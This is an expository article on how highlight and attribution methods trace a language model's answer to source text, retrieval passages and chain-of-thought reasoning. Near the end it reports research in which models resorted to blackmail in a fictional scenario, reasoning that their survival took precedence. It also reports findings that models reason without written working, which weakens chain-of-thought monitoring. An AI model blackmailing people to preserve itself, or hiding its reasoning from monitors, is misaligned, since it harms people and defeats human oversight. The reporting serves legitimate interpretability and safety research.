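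With two longer passages, the methods also had opposite biases. Feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to rank the later passage higher, even when the answer came from the earlier one. Attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier passage. The biases remained when the researchers swapped the order of the passages, so the content didn't cause them. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the models or the methods did. But the methods were applied to the same answers from the same models, so the opposite biases can't both accurately describe what the models did.

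This could mean that a highlight appears in the second of two documents mainly because that document is closer to the question. Rerunning the explanation with the documents swapped would be a quick check.

These results are for tokens, and sentence highlights might do better. The researchers examined 50 failures from each dataset, in which the model had copied the answer from the context but none of the top five tokens was the answer. In about half of the ConflictQA failures and a third of the Fakepedia failures, the method had highlighted a nearby name or description instead. If that text was in the same sentence as the answer, a sentence highlight would have been correct. Sentence highlights would not fix other failures, such as highlights on "The", on punctuation, or on the question itself.

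### Good removal scores, little information about the source

Sun and colleagues also calculated removal scores for two of the models on two datasets. The table shows average comprehensiveness with one contradicting passage; higher scores are better.

| Method | World Capital, Qwen2.5-7B | World Capital, Pythia-6.9B | Fakepedia, Qwen2.5-7B | Fakepedia, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 122.7 | 113.6 | 843.7 | 815.6 |
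| Integrated gradients | 118.0 | 114.5 | 834.6 | 811.1 |
| Attention | 127.9 | 96.4 | 849.1 | 614.1 |
| MechLight | 119.3 | 104.2 | 819.0 | 691.1 |

For the Qwen model, attention had the highest score on both datasets, although it was one of the two worst methods for showing whether a model had used the context. MechLight, the best method overall, never had the highest score. In a later doctoral thesis, Sun concludes that highlighted tokens can score as highly faithful on such tests and still be poor indicators of context use.

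The table supports a weaker version of that conclusion, that ranking methods by removal scores can put the wrong one on top. For the Pythia model, attention had the lowest scores, so the removal test agreed with the benchmark. The paper calls the poor results of attention and integrated gradients surprising given their removal scores, but later takes the strength of feature ablation and MechLight as a sign that faithfulness and usefulness go together. The table also has no row for randomly chosen tokens to show what a bad score would be, and its numbers are far too large to be ordinary losses in log-probability for a short answer, so only their order means much.

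Sun and colleagues acknowledge a larger limitation of the benchmark. They can tell whether an answer came from the text or the model's memory only when the two disagree. When the two agree, they have no known source to check a highlight against.

### The same knowledge in the text and in the weights

To study cases where the context agrees with what the model already knows, Trinh and colleagues controlled the model's knowledge. They trained three models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, further on cybersecurity texts. Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the training had taught both models relevant knowledge.

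Each of the 1,987 questions came with six passages. Three were from the training texts, so their content was in both the context and the weights. The other three were from a separate collection that the models hadn't seen during the extra training. The researchers tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, which compares the hidden states of answer tokens with those of context tokens.

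They first checked whether each method ranked the six passages in the same order before and after the extra training. Their consistency score is

$$(1-\rho)\sum_{d} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d$$

where $A_d$ is the share of passages that the two rankings have in common among their top $d$. With $\rho = 0.5$, half of the weight depends on whether both rankings have the same passage at the top.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
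|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two unrelated rankings of six passages would score about a third by this formula, so some of the methods barely did better than chance. The results also don't show how much of the change came from the new knowledge. If several passages had nearly equal scores, any extra training could have changed their order. A comparison with models trained on unrelated texts would help to settle this.

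The other test asked whether the scores could separate the passages the model had trained on from those it hadn't. None of the methods labels passages in this way, so Trinh and colleagues added rules. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as a context source if it had at least an equal share of the total positive score, which is one sixth here. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they divided each passage's score by the highest one to get $s$, and measured how well the model could recover the answer without context, $p_\emptyset$. A passage counted as a context source if

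$$s \ge p_\emptyset (1 - s)$$

If $p_\emptyset$ is 0.9, a passage needs about 47% of the top score. The best method scored 0.52, compared with 0.5 for random labelling.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods can't separate the two sources. That is true of the scores combined with these rules, but the test requires identifying which passages were in the training data, and a passage's influence on the answer can't show that. The test includes only questions that the model could answer without any context after the extra training, so the model may not have needed any of the six passages, including the three it had never seen. A method could measure perfectly whether each passage changed the answer and still score 0.5.

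### What a near-zero score means

Trinh and colleagues count a near-zero score for a supporting passage, like the one in their pandas example, as a failure. They want a method to score such a passage highly even if the model learned the same thing in training, because the passage still contains the knowledge needed for the answer. Otherwise, they argue, a system might discard a passage that someone needs to verify the answer.

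On a causal reading, the near-zero score is correct, and a high score would predict a change that doesn't happen. This reading seems better suited to a method that claims to measure influence. Trinh and colleagues define a passage as important if it helps the model answer correctly, which is close to saying that it supports the correct answer. Their definition also leaves out sentences that mislead a model, such as S2 in the "March 2022" answer.

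They are right that the number alone is ambiguous, however, because it doesn't show why deletion had no effect. Two further tests can narrow this down. Here is how they might turn out for S3 in the Harwick text:

| Why deleting S3 changes little | "June 2023" without any relevant text | Answer if S3 gives the year as 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| S4 also gives the date | Unlikely | Could be either year |
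| The model knows the date but follows the text | Likely | June 2024 |
| The model knows the date and ignores the text | Likely | June 2023 |

For the middle column, replacing the context with unrelated text is safer than leaving it empty. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adding a passage, relevant or not, kept models from using an answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases. The same effect means a known fact won't always get a near-zero score. If the remaining Harwick sentences keep the model from using what it learned, deleting S3 could still make "June 2023" much less likely.

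### Reading a fact the model already knew

The model may have used a sentence even if its score is near zero. It could take the date from S3 when S3 is there and from memory when it isn't, and the answer would be the same both times.

There is some evidence that models rely more on the text they are given than on memory. *Three Regimes* reports that four of its five models followed a single contradicting source in 94% to 100% of cases, whether certainty was low or high. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of Llama and Phi models answering factual questions and found that they made little use of memory when the context was available. The information behind the answer came mostly from the context rather than from the name in the question, which would normally trigger recall. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric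 knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) found similar results for Llama 2 and Phi-2 on more than 1,200 known facts, although GPT-4 had written the contexts for the study.

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's hidden states whether an answer came from the context or from memory. They built the training examples so that each answer had only one possible source, removing a name from the passage if the model could produce it from memory and leaving it in otherwise. The classifier had an F1 of up to 0.96 on new examples of this kind. On questions that the model could answer from either source, the classifier labeled 87.1% of the answers as coming from the context.

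That figure fits the other findings, but nobody can check it because the true source of those answers is unknown. The classifier may partly detect that the answer appears in the passage. Its score fell to 0.72 when the passages contained the answer in an unrelated role. It also attributes each answer to the context as a whole rather than to a specific sentence.

Researchers can also ask the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this with four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, giving each a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The models named the document as the source when it stated that Paris is the capital, and their own knowledge when the document was irrelevant.

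The researchers then changed the stored results of the models' earlier processing before asking about the source. Removing or replacing the stored results for the document never changed the reply. Replacing those for the question and answer with results from another run, with the same wording but a different document, changed the reply every time. The replies therefore depended on something left over from when the models answered, not on rereading the document to see whether it matched the answer.

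This doesn't establish that the replies are accurate. Afendulev and colleagues included only runs in which the model gave the expected reply, and they point out that the stored results may reflect that a suitable document was available, not that the model used it. One experiment does suggest that the results are connected to which source the model used. They gave two of the models a document with a false answer and, while the models were answering, shifted their internal signals along the direction that separated the two kinds of reply. This made 71% and 51% of answers switch from the document to memory, and 85% and 73% switch from memory to the document, although the instructions favoured the original source.

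### Checking an answer and explaining a model

Someone checking "June 2023" needs to see S3 even though its score is near zero. A near-zero score is also no reason to remove a passage from a document collection, because the model that replaces this one may have no other source for the date.

The near-zero score is more useful to a developer trying to explain the model's behaviour. If S3 turned out to be wrong or confidential, the developer could tell from the score that deleting it wouldn't stop the model from giving the date. The score wouldn't show whether the model would use a corrected date in S3, because a model that answers from memory when the sentence is missing may still follow the sentence when it is present. To find out, the developer would have to change the date in S3 and ask again.

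## What do highlights miss when a model reasons at length before answering?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, often for thousands of tokens. For the Harwick question, such a model might write "The text says the bridge reopened June 2023, and the newsletter agrees", then answer "June 2023". By the time it writes the answer, the date is in its reasoning as well as in S3 and S4. The source sentences may have influenced the answer only through that reasoning.

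### Fixed reasoning hides the source

When deletion methods score one statement in a longer response, they keep everything before it fixed, including any reasoning. If $T$ is the reasoning and $A$ the final answer, the score for removing the sentences $H$ is

$$\log p(A \mid C, Q, T) - \log p(A \mid C \setminus H, Q, T)$$

$T$ appears in both terms, so the model can still copy the date from its reasoning after the source is removed. The table uses invented probabilities to compare this with a model that answers directly.

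| Context | "June 2023", answering directly | "June 2023", after the fixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All five sentences | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Without S3 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Without S3 and S4 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Removing both S3 and S4 gives a log-probability drop of 2.89 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The 0.02 correctly shows that the model hardly needed either sentence while writing the final words, but it doesn't show where the reasoning got the date. Holding the reasoning fixed is therefore another possible cause of a near-zero score, alongside repeated evidence and parametric memory.

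Highlights miss the source of a mistake in the same way. If the reasoning says "Repairs took a year, so it reopened in March 2022", removing S1 and S2 barely affects the answer "March 2022", so the highlights don't show a developer which sentence the model misread.

The full probability of an answer averages over all the reasoning the model might write:

$$p(A \mid C, Q) = \sum_{T} p(T \mid C, Q)\; p(A \mid C, Q, T)$$

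Removing a sentence can change both factors. Fixing the reasoning measures only the change in the second, for a single $T$.

### Generating the reasoning again

The most direct remedy is to delete a sentence, have the model reason from the beginning, and count how often it still reaches the same answer. This accounts for every way the sentence can affect the answer, but it requires far more computation than ordinary leave-one-out. With 98 sentences, 100 samples for each deletion and 4,000 tokens of reasoning per sample, the model would generate about 40 million tokens. Ordinary leave-one-out takes 99 runs and generates no new text.

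The results are also noisy, because a model can reach different answers from the same text. If it gives a particular answer about half the time, two sets of 100 samples can differ by 14 percentage points by chance. Detecting a drop from 0.90 to 0.88 would take roughly 2,000 samples of each version. Regenerating the reasoning doesn't solve the problem of S3 and S4 either, because the model can still take the date from whichever one remains.

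Researchers disagree about whether the extra computation is necessary. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single piece of reasoning is not enough to support causal claims, because the model could have reached its answer in many other ways. Their approach suits someone deciding whether to remove S3 from a document collection, who needs to know what the model would usually do without it. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, keep the reasoning fixed because they want to explain the particular steps a user might see. This is more useful for investigating what went wrong when the model gave a particular wrong answer.

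### Which reasoning sentences matter

If the answer came from the reasoning, a system could highlight sentences in the reasoning instead of the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this thought attribution. They applied AT2, which uses attention weights to predict the effects of deleting text, to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. They used 400 examples from each of two datasets, one of questions about passages and one of opinions on global issues. AT2 performed about as well relative to the other methods as it had on source sentences. When an example included a context, they scored its sentences alongside those of the reasoning. In that setup, S3 would probably score lower than the reasoning sentence that repeats it.

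In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested how important each sentence in a model's reasoning was by having the model regenerate the solution from that point. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. The model continued 100 times from just before each sentence, or about 14,400 times for a solution of average length.

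An important sentence, by their main definition, is one that changes the final answers the model goes on to give. Let $r_i$ be the original sentence and $r_i'$ the one the model writes in its place. They keep only the continuations in which the two differ in meaning, and compare the resulting answers with those that follow the original sentence:

$$\text{importance}(r_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid r_i' \not\approx r_i)\;\|\;p(A \mid r_i)\,\big]$$

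They also tried a simpler test, interrupting the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer. Calculations mattered most by that test, whereas the main definition ranked sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step as most important. The results differ because a calculation often follows automatically from a plan the model has already chosen.

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20. In its thirteenth sentence it switches to converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

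These problems had no source documents, but the result suggests that source highlights can miss a decisive step in the model's reasoning. In the Harwick case, that step might be "Wait, I should check whether the repairs finished on time." That sentence leads the model to find S3; otherwise it would add a year to March 2021. The decision to check isn't in the source, so highlighting source sentences can't show it.

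Measures that take less compute than regeneration agreed with it only weakly. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and recorded the effect on later sentences. The rank correlation with the regeneration results averaged 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since the two methods measure partly different things, but the correlation is too low for one method to replace the other.

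Deleting a reasoning sentence also may not remove its content. If we delete "The bridge reopened in June 2023" from the reasoning, the model can reread S3 and write it again. Macar and colleagues therefore regenerate the reasoning repeatedly until the idea no longer appears. They used this method on four models that resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" look like a motive, yet removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Like highlights on a source, highlights on reasoning can be plausible but unfaithful.

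### From the answer back to the source

Several methods try to connect the answer to the source without regenerating anything. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, score the reasoning and the answer together:

$$\log p(T, A \mid C, Q) = \log p(T \mid C, Q) + \log p(A \mid C, Q, T)$$

Removing S3 and S4 makes the reasoning "reopened June 2023" much less likely, so the first term now reflects their influence. DeltaTrace runs the model once with the full text and once with all the source tokens masked. It then works backwards through the model's calculations to divide the difference between the two runs among the tokens. The shares add up to the total difference, so summing them over a sentence gives that sentence's share. A negative share means the token made the response less likely.

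Liang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B by deleting the top-ranked text and measuring how quickly the probability of the whole response fell. The method had the best result of seven on 10 of 13 tasks. On MoreHopQA, whose questions require combining facts, it scored 0.07 (lower is better), compared with 0.13 for an earlier tracing method called FlashTrace and 0.25 for plain deletion.

That test rewards highlights that explain the whole response, which may not explain the answer. Suppose the reasoning includes "The market on Saturdays is irrelevant here." Removing S5 would make that sentence very unlikely, so S5 could get a high score even though it had no effect on the date.

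Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the route step by step. Their method, CAGE, scores how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier one, including those in the prompt. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the reasoning sentence gets 0.6 of its weight from S3 and 0.4 from S4, while the answer gets 0.95 from the reasoning, 0.03 from S3 and 0.02 from S4. The total for S3 is

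$$0.03 + 0.95 \times 0.6 = 0.60$$

and the total for S4 is 0.40. With longer reasoning, CAGE adds up all the routes. If $W$ is the table of direct weights, the totals are $W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots$, where each power covers routes with one more step. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar sum for models that read images as well as text.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on arithmetic questions with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit was within 50% of an equal share. With Llama 3 8B and deletion-based scores, including the routes through the reasoning raised coverage from 26% to 44%. CAGE also did better in all the deletion tests they report in the main paper.

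CAGE scales each sentence's weights to add up to 1, so all the credit eventually reaches the prompt. If the model recalled the date from training, CAGE would still divide full credit among the prompt's sentences, however little each one mattered. Its totals therefore show only how much each prompt sentence mattered relative to the others.

Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, removes each source and reasoning sentence in turn and records the effect on every later sentence. For five source sentences and 20 sentences of reasoning and answer, this takes 26 runs, including one with nothing removed. In deletion tests on school mathematics problems with one DeepSeek model, AttriCoT scored 231 (higher is better). The attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors* scored 196, and the model's own rankings of the sentences scored at most 107. These tests favour AttriCoT because they also work by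 deletion.

The scores also suggest when models use the source. Reliance on the input was high at the start, fell as the reasoning developed, and usually rose again between the middle and about four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the model is checking its answer against the question at that point, though they haven't yet confirmed this. If they are right, tracing only the first mention of a fact could miss a later check that kept it in the answer.

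Conversations with software agents have the same problem on a larger scale. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, describe an airline agent that promises a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution points to a message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention whether the insurance applies. Their method traces each of the agent's earlier messages back in turn until it reaches the customer's statement of a health reason. Across four open-weight models, the method raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%.

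The units were whole messages. Language models labelled the correct sources from the transcripts and people checked a sample, so the labels show where the information appears to have come from. GPT-4.1 wrote many of the conversations, while other models supplied the attribution scores. The results are good evidence that tracing helps a reader find the original information, but much weaker evidence about what influenced GPT-4.1.

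### Influence that the reasoning doesn't mention

A source can also affect the reasoning without appearing in it. Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They chose 40 questions where the wrong hint was effective, and for each one found reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue.

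The more of the reasoning the researchers copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Some increase was inevitable, since they had chosen reasoning that ended in the hinted answer. But across their examples, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, which suggests the hint also made the model less likely to reconsider.

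Highlighting only the source sentences that the reasoning quotes or paraphrases can miss other influential ones. For example, a remark in a contract that "both parties regard this clause as routine" might make a model check the clause less carefully without leaving a recognisable trace in the reasoning.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

Models can also work out intermediate steps without writing them down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

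According to the institute's figures, reported in the Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text in initial training, and with some architectural changes. They expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

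Adding a year to March 2021 is much easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so a model could misread S2, do the sum without writing it out, and write only "The bridge closed in March 2021, so it reopened in March 2022." The absence of S2 from the written reasoning is therefore no evidence that the model didn't use it.

Deleting S2 and generating the reasoning again could still show that the wrong date depended on S2, because that test doesn't depend on what the model writes down. It wouldn't show that the model had mistaken a plan for a fact.
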